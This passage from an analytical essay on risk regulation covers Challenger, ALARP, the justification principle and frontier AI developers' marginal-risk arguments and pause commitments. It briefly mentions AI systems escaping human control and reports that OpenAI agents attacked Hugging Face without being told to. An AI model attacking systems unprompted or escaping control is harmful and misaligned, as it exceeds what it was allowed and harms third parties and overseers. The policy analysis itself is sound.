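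In *The ETTO Principle* (2009), Erik Hollnagel, another Danish safety researcher, described an "efficiency–thoroughness trade-off" that does not require any drift. Checking a job takes time away from doing it, and nobody can check everything, so people rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that a colleague has already checked. They keep using these shortcuts because they usually work. But if a fitter hurries because an inspector will look at the valve later, and the inspector signs quickly because the fitter is known to be careful, the valve goes unchecked even though each had a reasonable excuse.

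Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, sharply criticises Hollnagel's wider theory and says that his account of ordinary safety engineering barely resembles what engineers have done for at least 70 years. Her criticism does not refute the trade-off he describes, but good design can reduce it. Leveson suggests, for example, fitting speed regulators to factory vehicles instead of relying on drivers to obey a limit, so that a driver in a hurry cannot save time by speeding. However, workers still have to maintain the regulators, and they can also be in a hurry.

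### The decision to launch Challenger

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint, but they became stiff in the cold and sealed more slowly.

Rasmussen's model fits the years before the launch. Engineers found O-ring damage after a flight as early as 1981. The original design did not allow for such damage, but NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, judged it acceptable, and each safe return made that judgement seem better founded. In January 1985, after the coldest launch yet, engineers found the worst leakage of hot gas past the seals. O-ring damage had become a normal result of a flight. Thiokol began work on a better joint, but the flights continued. NASA had promised a busy schedule, and grounding the fleet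 would have been expensive.

The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch. The forecast was far colder. The launch had already been delayed several times, and NASA officials challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers conferred privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then reversed its advice. At launch the air temperature was 36°F (2°C).

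The people in the discussion could see the consequences of another delay, but nobody knew exactly where the limits of safe operation lay. The engineers had little data on cold joints and could not prove that the seals would fail. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that they had been expected to prove that the launch was unsafe. A safety case would have required proof that it was safe, so the lack of data would have been a reason to wait.

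In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers followed their organisation's normal rules, which over the years had come to allow more and more damage, and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Her account supports Rasmussen's point that drift does not require anyone to choose danger. Such a drift is easy to trace after an accident, but the model does not predict when an accident will happen, and many organisations probably drift in the same way without one.

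Leveson could reply that the conflict existed only in the short term, since a delay of a few days would have set the shuttle program back far less than the two and a half years it then spent grounded. She could also blame the original design. Kletz asked whether the booster had to be made in sections, since a rocket without joints has no O-rings to fail. But Thiokol made the boosters in Utah and sent them to Florida by rail in segments, so even at the design stage, eliminating the joints would have required a different factory or another means of transport.

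Leveson acknowledges that such pressures exist. She writes that before the loss of Columbia, problems found through NASA's safety work delayed launches, which gave managers another reason to make that work a lower priority. Managers received a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline for the space station.

But she thinks organisations can detect and control the drift. The US Navy set up the SUBSAFE safety programme after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963, and by the time of her book it had lost no submarine that met the programme's requirements. After the loss of Columbia, NASA moved responsibility for safety standards outside its individual projects so that project managers could not weaken them. This is a sensible remedy, but NASA would not need it if safety never competed with a project's other goals.

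### Whether safer firms do better

In *The tension between worker safety and organization survival*, Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues (2020) followed more than 100,000 organisations in the American state of Oregon over 25 years, using injury claims to measure how safe each workplace was. In general, the organisations that provided a safe workplace were less likely to survive and survived for a shorter time, the opposite of what we would expect if safe work generally paid for itself. Those with the best chances of survival, mainly older and larger organisations, gained the most from not providing a safe workplace.

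The publisher's announcement, INFORMS's *New Research Suggests Safe Work Protocols Can Increase the Likelihood the Business* (2019), states that safe organisations fail more often "because it costs to be safe". The data do not establish this cause. Oregon State University's summary, *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* (2020), says the researchers could not explain why organisations with injury claims were more likely to survive. Some of the claims may result from a firm's success, since more orders can mean longer hours for staff and therefore more injuries.

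Injury claims are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a careful firm can have an unlucky year and a dangerous one can discourage its workers from reporting injuries. Leveson cites a report that many workers on the oil rig Deepwater Horizon, which exploded in 2010, had entered false data in its safety tracking system. A study of workers' injuries also cannot show whether it pays a company to prevent a rare explosion or to make a safer product.

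Still, the result is strong evidence against the idea that the market reliably rewards safety. To see why it might not, suppose a shortcut saves a company £1 million a year but creates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that would cost the company £500 million and other people £700 million. The company's expected loss is £0.5 million a year, so on average it gains from the shortcut. The total expected loss, including other people's, is £1.2 million a year, which is more than the shortcut saves. The company will also probably go decades without an accident, and during that time a more careful competitor will have higher costs.

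Financial pressure seems to affect safety much as Rasmussen described. EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the ‘Cost of Doing Business’ at Some Companies* reports that Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found more injuries at American companies under pressure to meet earnings forecasts. They attributed the increase to heavier workloads and lower spending.

Some evidence suggests that workplaces can become safer without sacrificing other goals. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 randomly inspected Californian workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed employment, sales, credit ratings or business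 survival.

Random selection makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the Oregon comparison. But a lack of detectable harm does not show a profit, and inspectors may mostly have prompted cheap improvements. The two results are compatible, because a firm might remove its most obvious dangers at little cost and still find that preventing every injury costs more than it saves. The only claim about cost in the Oregon study's summary is that preventing all harm to workers is more expensive than not doing so.

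Whether safety competes with other goals may also depend on how a firm organises its work. *Are safety and operational effectiveness contradictory requirements* describes research proposing that safety and efficiency support each other when a firm manages them together, and conflict when it manages them as separate and unequal functions. Leveson similarly complains that safety specialists work apart from designers, which is one reason she distrusts safety cases written for a finished design. *The differing impacts of operational and financial slack on occupational safety* cites studies in which quality and safety often improve together, but notes that many firms still face tension between safety and other goals, such as reducing waste.

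Some safe designs therefore pay for themselves, but not all do. A company should look for such designs early, when it is most likely to find them, but it cannot assume that one exists. It may be right that safety should come first even when it costs more, but that claim needs a moral argument, for instance about people who bear a risk for someone else's profit, because savings from better equipment cannot establish it.

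Safety is still part of what it means for a system to work, and this affects how a safety case should count costs. A company that wants to run a pressurised tank should include the price of a relief valve in the price of the tank, and not present a tank without one as a cheaper way of doing the same job. But the company cannot use this principle to decide whether it needs a third valve.

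## The view that holding back can itself increase risk

Some frontier AI developers argue that if a careful developer stops while less careful ones carry on, the same people are still in danger, possibly more than before. They reason that if a model helps someone start a pandemic, or an AI system escapes human control, people could die anywhere in the world, whichever company built it. A chemical company deciding whether its tank needs a third relief valve, by contrast, has no reason to consider its competitors' tanks, because a worse plant in another town doesn't affect the safety of its own neighbours.

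On this view, a developer should base its decisions on marginal risk, the risk its action adds compared with not acting. A model that is dangerous on its own might add little to the total risk if other models are already just as dangerous. It might even reduce the total by replacing something worse.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. It argues that if one developer paused to work on safety while others continued without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

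In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a leading company can make the others safer by example, which he calls a "race to the top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

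Joe Benton left a safety team at Anthropic in 2026. In a post quoted in the Associated Press article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), he wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies can either stop and let less conscientious people take their place, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic judged its models by the risk they themselves posed. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the company's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, backed by a commitment to pause.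 Anthropic had always left itself room to revise this if other developers did not make similar commitments, but readers could easily take the commitment as unconditional.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. PC Gamer quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

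The policy now has two lists of safeguards. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second covers what it thinks the whole industry should do, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to doing alone. The lists differ, for example, on models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon. For these models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and would apply them to a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry make it unlikely that even a well-funded team could get around the safeguards or do catastrophic harm with a stolen model. Anthropic expects this to require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation.

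Anthropic still commits to delaying in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models. These are models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose work on AI research plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Until it does, it will delay development and deployment as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at this level, or about to reach it, can make such an argument. It must then match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can.

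Neither commitment applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which may be the usual situation. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage of his essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A single careless competitor is also enough to keep the second commitment from applying. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer's blog post on techtrenches.dev, makes the same complaint about an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

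In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, even when it is not obliged to. In the current version, it adds that it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer even outside the two situations.

The policy also restricts how Anthropic may use the marginal-risk argument. The company may conclude that AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk across the industry, but justify going ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small. If so, its published risk report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe any benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide, but if the argument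 plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report.

These are real restrictions, because a company that wants to use the argument must publicly admit that the overall danger is high. But they govern how Anthropic makes the decision and don't set a level of risk at which it must hold back.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

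The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the associated risks before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold. For a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. When OpenAI announced this version, it said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

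OpenAI set four conditions for the adjustment. It would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's adjustment responds to something a rival has already done, whereas Anthropic's commitments to delay also depend on what competitors may soon develop.

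Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, but its last condition prevents the worst outcome, in which each company undercuts the one before. If every developer adopted and obeyed the clause, none would become less careful than the least careful developer. But that developer would determine how far the others could lower their standards, which is the situation Anthropic describes as a reason to keep going.

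Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, since they protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them, and said its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This is looser than OpenAI's clause because it can apply even if no rival has released anything, and it has no comparable list of conditions.

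This reasoning is stronger for some safeguards than for others. If a rival gives everyone a model that explains how to make a particular weapon, filtering the same explanation out of another model achieves little. But a company's loss of control of its own AI system is no less dangerous because a rival is careless. A developer that relies on marginal risk therefore needs to make the argument separately for each danger.

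### When proceeding lowers the risk

Suppose a firm's new system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a less careful rival's system has a 3% chance. Whether the world is better off if the firm proceeds depends on how the rival responds.

If there is room for only one system, and the rival deploys only when the firm holds back, then proceeding replaces a 3% risk with a 2% risk. If the rival deploys either way, the world faces both risks. Assuming they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

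1 − (0.98 × 0.97) = 4.94%

Holding back would have left the risk at 3%, so the firm makes the world more dangerous by proceeding, even though it is more careful than its rival.

Holding back may also slow the rival, which no longer has a competitor at its heels. Suppose it uses the extra time to improve its safeguards and halves its risk to 1.5%. Proceeding is then worse in both cases:

| What the rival does | Risk if the firm holds back | Risk if the firm proceeds | Change from proceeding |
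|---|---|---|---|
| Deploys only if the firm holds back | 3% | 2% | −1 point |
| Deploys either way | 3% | 4.94% | +1.94 points |
| Deploys only if the firm holds back, but halves its risk first | 1.5% | 2% | +0.5 points |
| Deploys either way, but halves its risk if the firm holds back | 1.5% | 4.94% | +3.44 points |

The firm can rarely be sure which row describes its situation. If the rival will certainly deploy at a 3% risk when the firm holds back, proceeding lowers the total risk only if doing so has at least a 66% chance of keeping the rival's system off the market. That is a lot to expect in an industry where several companies sell competing models.

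Anthropic could answer that its case rests less on displacing rivals than on influencing them. With one rival, the firm would have to cut that rival's risk from 3% to about 1% to make up for its own 2%. With five rivals at 3% each, it would need far less influence over each one. The total risk is 14.1% if the firm holds back, and reducing each rival's risk to 2.6% is enough to make proceeding worthwhile.

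But small harmful influences add up in the same way. If the firm's example lowered the risk from each of its five rivals to 2.5%, the total risk, including the firm's own, would be 13.7%. If competition from the firm raised the risk from each rival to 3.5%, the total would be 18.0%. So the case for proceeding can depend on whether the firm raises or lowers the risk from each rival by half a percentage point, which nobody can measure.

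Amodei acknowledges that although a race to the top works better for the leading company, being ahead "also accelerates the field". He still believes that Anthropic's record supports its strategy overall. His evidence about recruitment makes the good influence plausible, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic's competition has sped up its rivals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy induces other companies to join both the race for better safety practices and the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He also notes Amodei's concession that a company can still set an example from second place, though a weaker one.

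Anthropic describes the situation as a collective action problem, but the numbers show that this is not quite enough to support its conclusion. In overfishing, a standard example of such a problem, a boat that stays in port loses its income but still saves a few fish. Similarly, a developer in the second row of the table loses a great deal by holding back but makes the world somewhat safer. That may explain why a company won't pause alone. To show that pausing would make the world less safe, Anthropic also has to show that it would lead to displacement or a loss of good influence.

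### Every developer can make the same argument

Suppose the firm and its rival each believe that their own system carries a 2% risk and the other's 3%, and each expects to keep the other off the market. Both will proceed, believing that they are reducing the risk. If both systems in fact carry a 3% risk and both reach the market, the total risk is 5.9%, almost twice what it would have been if one firm had held back.

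A developer could easily be wrong in believing that it is more careful than its competitors. It knows its own precautions in detail but learns about theirs mostly from published documents and from failures that reach the news. It also has a financial incentive to conclude that it is the careful one. The marginal-risk argument therefore depends on a company's estimate of its own risk, as a tolerability limit does, and also on its opinion of its competitors and its forecast of what they will do.

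In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz made a related criticism of the February 2026 policy. He thought Anthropic had basically given up hard commitments and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. Still, he preferred that the company change its policy openly rather than keep a commitment it might later break quietly.

The developers' main reply is that outsiders should judge the arguments. Anthropic admits that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ideally decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate. Its own policy does not yet give third parties that power. It guarantees a full external review only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that the public could not assess its conclusions, or when the Long-Term Benefit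 Trust asks for one. The reviewers can publish their disagreement, but they have no veto.

A company can also point to the sacrifices it has made for caution. In October 2026 the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed reasons to doubt Anthropic's account of itself, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the loss of the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices, including very strict filters on biological questions, the delayed release of a model called Mythos, and support for SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI. Such sacrifices are good evidence that a company is sincere about safety, but weaker evidence that its presence makes the industry safer, because a sincere company can still speed up a race.

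### The argument has no upper limit

The comparison favors proceeding at any level of danger, as long as the rival's system is more dangerous. If the firm's system had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's had a 30% chance, and only one of them could reach the market, proceeding would still lower the risk. A careful company could make a series of such decisions, each slightly better than the alternative, and end up building something that nobody would have accepted at the outset.

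A fixed risk threshold would rule out exceeding the limit on the grounds that a competitor would create more danger. Someone who thinks people have a claim not to face serious danger would add that a company is responsible for the danger it creates, even when another company would have created more. British safety regulation also gives no weight to the comparison. A chemical company whose plant is above the tolerability limit cannot keep it open by showing that its customers would otherwise buy from a more dangerous plant.

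Defenders can reply that a British regulator can close both plants, while a company that sets itself a limit stops only itself. If people face a 30% risk instead of 20% because the firm kept to its limit, the firm has protected its own record by exposing them to more danger. This reply is strong when the rival's behaviour is fixed. Anthropic's own definition depends on that condition, since it compares the risks from its systems with those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The risk from a rival is avoidable if the rival would slow down when the firm did, or if a government could stop them both.

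The argument therefore gives developers a reason to want common rules, and it is hard to believe a company that makes the argument without working for such rules. Anthropic partly accepts this, since its policy requires it to report its efforts to encourage regulation whenever it relies on marginal risk.

### Proposals to slow down together

An agreement changes the calculation because the company no longer has to guess how its rival will respond. If both companies in the example wait until they have halved their risks, to 1% and 1.5%, the total risk when they deploy is about 2.5%, compared with 4.9% if neither waits.

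In September 2026 Amodei proposed something like this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he had changed his mind about the pace of progress because companies were increasingly using AI to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time well.

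He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access like its employees', so they could check whether it followed its stated practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This might require the American government to waive competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, while keeping their restrictions on selling China advanced chips.

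The order makes sense given the objections to marginal risk. Outside evaluators would give each company better evidence about the others than those companies' own publications do, and an agreement to slow down does little if nobody can tell who is keeping it. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed on the need to pace frontier development.

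Amodei's November essay turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that companies would have to assess risks before they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. The outline would also require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic meanwhile adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exemption for safety research, and delayed training its next model.

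The same post objects that nobody outside the company can check such voluntary measures. Anthropic chose the original training date, decides when its security is good enough to start, and decides which research counts as safety research. This criticism is fair when applied to a promise, but it is weaker against the proposed law because regulators and embedded evaluators would do the checking.

OpenAI made its own proposal in late November 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*. It complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards, and that its pause in September had come at "a real competitive cost". It proposed two principles. The first is to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that could move as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is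 to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

OpenAI would rely on perplexity, alongside other tests, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI has begun publishing its own figures to help establish a common measure. One number is easier to compare than a long safety report, but the companies would have to test their models on the same text. Later training can also teach a model new skills without making it better at predicting text, so two models with the same perplexity may not be equally dangerous. OpenAI wants the criteria for going past the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

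OpenAI also says that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make this commitment. The commitment limits absolute risk, which is hard to reconcile with the April 2025 clause under which OpenAI could relax its requirements in response to a rival's release, unless OpenAI treats loss of control as an exception.

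Neither company proposes to stop. Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of authoritarian states and partly because he thinks developers can build AI safely. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI may develop, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic slowdown cannot be enough.

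Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. He therefore accepts the marginal-risk argument as a last resort. He disagrees with Amodei about whether to assume in advance that the rival will not stop, or to pause first and find out.

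## Whether the analysis includes the option of not proceeding

Lifland's plan to pause first and find out what a rival does makes sense only if stopping is being considered. The ALARP test doesn't require considering it, because the test only compares an activity with and without each extra precaution. In *Marshall v. Gotham Co. Ld* (1954), as in *Edwards*, part of a mine had fallen in, and the dispute was about how to secure it. The owner in *Marshall* had tested the roof by tapping it and had not used props. Nobody in either case asked whether the mine was worth working.

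### A plant whose risks are ALARP but not worth taking

Suppose a small chemical plant exposes each of 500 neighbours to a 1 in 20,000 annual chance of death, half the tolerability limit for the public. The expected number of deaths is 0.025 a year. At £2 million per death prevented, the harm from this risk is valued at £50,000 a year. Everything the owner, staff and customers gain from the plant, minus every cost except the danger to the neighbours, comes to £40,000 a year.

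The plant already meets good practice, and the owner can think of only two further measures:

| Option | Yearly cost of measure | Value of risk removed | Cost divided by benefit | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the plant as it is | None | None | – | −£10,000 |
| Fit automatic valves | £120,000 | £10,000 | 12 | −£120,000 |
| Move the storage tank | £300,000 | £25,000 | 12 | −£285,000 |
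| Do not run the plant | – | £50,000 | – | £0 |

Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the owner may refuse both measures, so the risks are ALARP and the plant runs, at a loss to society of £10,000 a year. The ALARP test leaves out the best option, which is in the last row.

Changing the disproportion factor wouldn't solve this. An economist who used a factor of 1 would also reject the valves and the new tank, and would leave the plant running unless someone added the last row.

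Defenders of ALARP can reply that safety inspectors should not decide whether a product is worth making, because that decision belongs to customers, planners and Parliament. This division of labour is reasonable if those deciding know how much risk will remain. Customers seldom know this, and the price they pay doesn't reflect the danger to neighbours unless the owner has to compensate those neighbours. Planners may have to decide before the design is detailed enough for anyone to estimate the risk.

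### Where someone can refuse

A tolerability limit can stop an activity regardless of its benefits, but it wouldn't stop this plant, because its neighbours face only half the permitted risk.

Duty holders are also supposed to try to eliminate a hazard before they try to control it. Giving up the activity would eliminate it, but regulators usually mean something narrower, such as making the same product with a less dangerous chemical. In HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, written for staff who assess designs, "design" includes the choice between different ways of making an end product, but the decision whether to make it comes before design.

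HSE sees the most scope for reducing risk during design, which begins when engineers choose a basic concept. It recommends starting with the safest practicable design. The duty holder should adopt that design unless it can show that doing so is not reasonably practicable, in which case it considers the next safest, and so on down the list. HSE finds it hard to see how a duty holder could show that its risks are ALARP without mentioning the options it discarded. The list includes only designs, so it leaves out the option of not building a plant, which would be safer than any of them.

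HSE also expects a new plant to be no riskier than the best existing plants with a comparable function. This could rule out a poor design, but only by comparing one plant with another.

Inspectors have the least power early in a project, when the most options are open. Before a company has selected its concept for a major hazard site, they can generally only advise. For some designs they have no formal power to call a halt, even if they have serious concerns. HSE suggests that they warn the company it could face enforcement problems once the plant is in use, by which time the company will have paid for it.

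Licensing gives a regulator a veto. ONR can refuse a nuclear site licence or stop work at a licensed site. In other workplaces, an inspector can use the 1974 Act to prohibit an activity that risks serious injury until the employer has fixed the problem. But these decisions have to be made on safety grounds, so an inspector couldn't close the plant in the example on the grounds that its product does too little good.

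### The justification principle

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations underlie most national rules on radiation protection, has three principles. Justification requires a practice to do more good than harm, so someone has to decide whether it does. Optimisation, which resembles ALARP, requires doses to be as low as reasonably achievable. Dose limits cap what any one person may receive from regulated sources, apart from medical treatment.

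Britain applies the first principle through the *Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004*. A class or type of practice is "justified" if its benefit to individuals or society outweighs the harm it may do to health. Nobody may begin a new type of practice until the government has found it justified. Types already in use before February 2018 may continue, but if a minister later decides one is not justified, it must stop by a set date. The person who decides must be functionally separate from anyone who promotes or uses the practice.

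Under the UK government's guidance on the regulations (2019), ministers decide on a general type of practice, such as a particular kind of reactor, and not on each site. They have to consider the whole practice, so they can't approve a reactor for its electricity and ignore its waste. Anyone may ask for a review of an existing practice if there is new and important evidence about how well it works or what effects it has.

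If the chemical plant had been a new use of radiation, a minister would have had to refuse it, because £40,000 of benefit does not outweigh £50,000 of harm. Unlike the gross disproportion test, the justification test gives benefit and harm equal weight. The government can therefore allow a new reactor design whose benefits only slightly outweigh its harms, but the operator must still reduce the risk until it is ALARP.

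Justification also doesn't require the practice to be the best way of getting the benefit. A reactor could be justified even if wind farms would provide the same electricity with less harm. The ICRP accepts this because it considers searching for the best alternative to be beyond the responsibility of radiation protection authorities.

### The decision on the Rolls-Royce reactor

The government announced a decision under these regulations in *Nuclear justification approved for Rolls-Royce Small Modular Reactor* (2026). The Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, had applied in July 2024 for a decision on a reactor that Rolls-Royce SMR plans to build largely from standardised parts. The environment secretary, Emma Reynolds, decided in March 2026 that the reactor was justified. Regulations to implement her decision, the *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations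 2026*, followed in July.

The UK government's *Justification decision on the Rolls Royce SMR* weighs the main benefits, which are low-carbon electricity, a more secure energy supply and jobs, against radiation exposure and the risk of an accident. The first project could power the equivalent of up to three million homes. The most exposed members of the public would receive a radiation dose of at most 0.3 millisieverts a year, compared with an average of 2.6 from all sources, most of them natural. A large nuclear accident in Britain could cost tens of billions of pounds, but the government thought the risk of one was low.

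Reynolds didn't put these on a common scale. The UK government acknowledged that nobody could yet determine the cost of the electricity or fully quantify the radiological effects of an accident. It still found the balance clear enough to drop a second consultation it had expected to hold.

The expected harm was low largely because the government assumed that regulators would later keep it low. Applying ALARP presupposes that someone has already decided the activity is worth having, but here that decision itself relied on ALARP. This is fine if someone reopens the decision when the later work to limit harm goes badly, which the regulations allow.

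Not proceeding was a legal option, but a refusal would have been embarrassing and expensive for the government, which had already committed a lot to proceeding. In 2021 it awarded a grant of up to £210 million for the design. It had since chosen Rolls-Royce SMR as preferred bidder to develop Britain's first small modular reactors, subject to final approvals, and had announced a site on Anglesey. The environment secretary doesn't run energy policy, which provides some separation, but she belongs to the same government.

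Fingleton's taskforce understandably wanted to shorten the process, which took about 20 months for the Rolls-Royce application. According to Burges Salmon's *Rolls-Royce SMR receives positive justification decision*, the taskforce recommended a law under which planning permission, the second stage of the regulators' assessment of a reactor design, or a nuclear site licence would each count as justification. Planning permission is a plausible substitute because planners consider whether a project is needed. The design assessment and the site licence are about how safely someone can build and run a reactor. If either were enough, a reactor could count as justified without anyone having weighed its benefits against its risks.

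### Whether lost output counts as a sacrifice

An analysis could also include the option of not proceeding by treating closure as another safety measure and applying the ALARP test to it. The sacrifice would then be the company's lost output.

HSE's rules on output lost during a shutdown are meant for temporary interruptions. If they were extended to permanent closure, the company could count all its lost profit as a cost, because it would never recover that profit.

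This gives the right answer for the £40,000 plant. Closing it would cost the owner at most £40,000 and remove £50,000 of risk, so the owner would have to close it even with a factor of 1.

But the same test would also close plants that do far more good than harm. Suppose another plant has the same £50,000 risk, makes £15,000 for its owner and is worth £200,000 to its customers. HSE counts only the duty holder's own costs, so the sacrifice is £15,000 and the plant has to close, although society gains £165,000 a year from it. Counting the customers' loss would raise the sacrifice to £215,000, but that is only 4.3 times the risk, so the plant would still have to close under a factor of 10. This bias towards safety is reasonable for deciding whether to buy a valve, but a comparison of all the benefits and harms, like the one in the justification rules, makes more sense for deciding whether a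 plant should exist.

### Closing a factory after a flood

The House of Lords considered lost output in *Latimer v AEC* (1953). On 31 August 1950, an exceptional rainstorm flooded a factory in Southall that employed about 4,000 people. The water mixed with oily coolant from channels in the floor and left a slippery film when it drained. The company had 40 men clean up and spread all its sawdust, about three tons, but this didn't cover the whole floor. The night shift still went ahead. Latimer, a machine operator, slipped while loading a heavy barrel onto a trolley, and the barrel crushed his ankle.

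One of his two claims was for negligence, which means failing to take the care that a reasonable employer would take. The trial judge accepted that the company had done everything it could to the floor but held that it should have closed the factory, or at least the dangerous part, and awarded him £550. The Court of Appeal reversed this decision, and the House of Lords upheld the reversal.

The Lords accepted that closure was a real option. Lord Tucker thought that even "such a drastic step" might be necessary if the danger to employees was grave enough. Lord Porter's list of what a court should consider included how important the work was and how serious it would be to shut the works and send the night shift home, so a court deciding negligence considers lost output as well as risk.

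Latimer lost because the court had almost no evidence for weighing closure of the factory against the risk of keeping it open. Nobody had suggested closure until the trial judge raised it during the closing speeches, so there was no evidence of how much disruption it would have caused or whether closing part of the factory would have been enough. Nobody else was known to have slipped, and Lord Asquith, who had written the famous sentence in *Edwards* four years earlier, thought the risk too small to justify closing.

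A similar lack of evidence had defeated the employer in *Edwards*, where the employer had the burden of proof. The National Coal Board had to show that propping the road was not reasonably practicable, whereas Latimer had to show that a reasonable employer would have closed the factory. If nobody has looked into the alternative, the side with the burden of proof loses.

Latimer's other claim was for breach of the Factories Act 1937, which required floors to be "properly maintained". This duty was absolute, so the employer's care and costs were irrelevant, but the Lords held that it didn't cover a temporary film of oil. Lord Tucker warned against expanding the duty of care in negligence until it was barely distinguishable from such absolute duties. The Factories Act 1961 later required employers to keep floors free of slippery substances so far as reasonably practicable. In *Williams v. Painter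 Brothers Ltd* (1968), Willmer, Winn and Davies had to consider that duty, including who bears the burden of proof.

An absolute legal duty can end an activity without anyone weighing its benefits against its risks. *John Summers & Sons Ld. v. Frost* (1955) concerned a grindstone that would have been unusable if the employer had fenced it as the Factories Act 1937 required. The House of Lords held that this was no excuse, so the employer could not lawfully use the grindstone at all. The result protects workers, but it would be the same however useful the machine's products were.

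### The Groningen gas field

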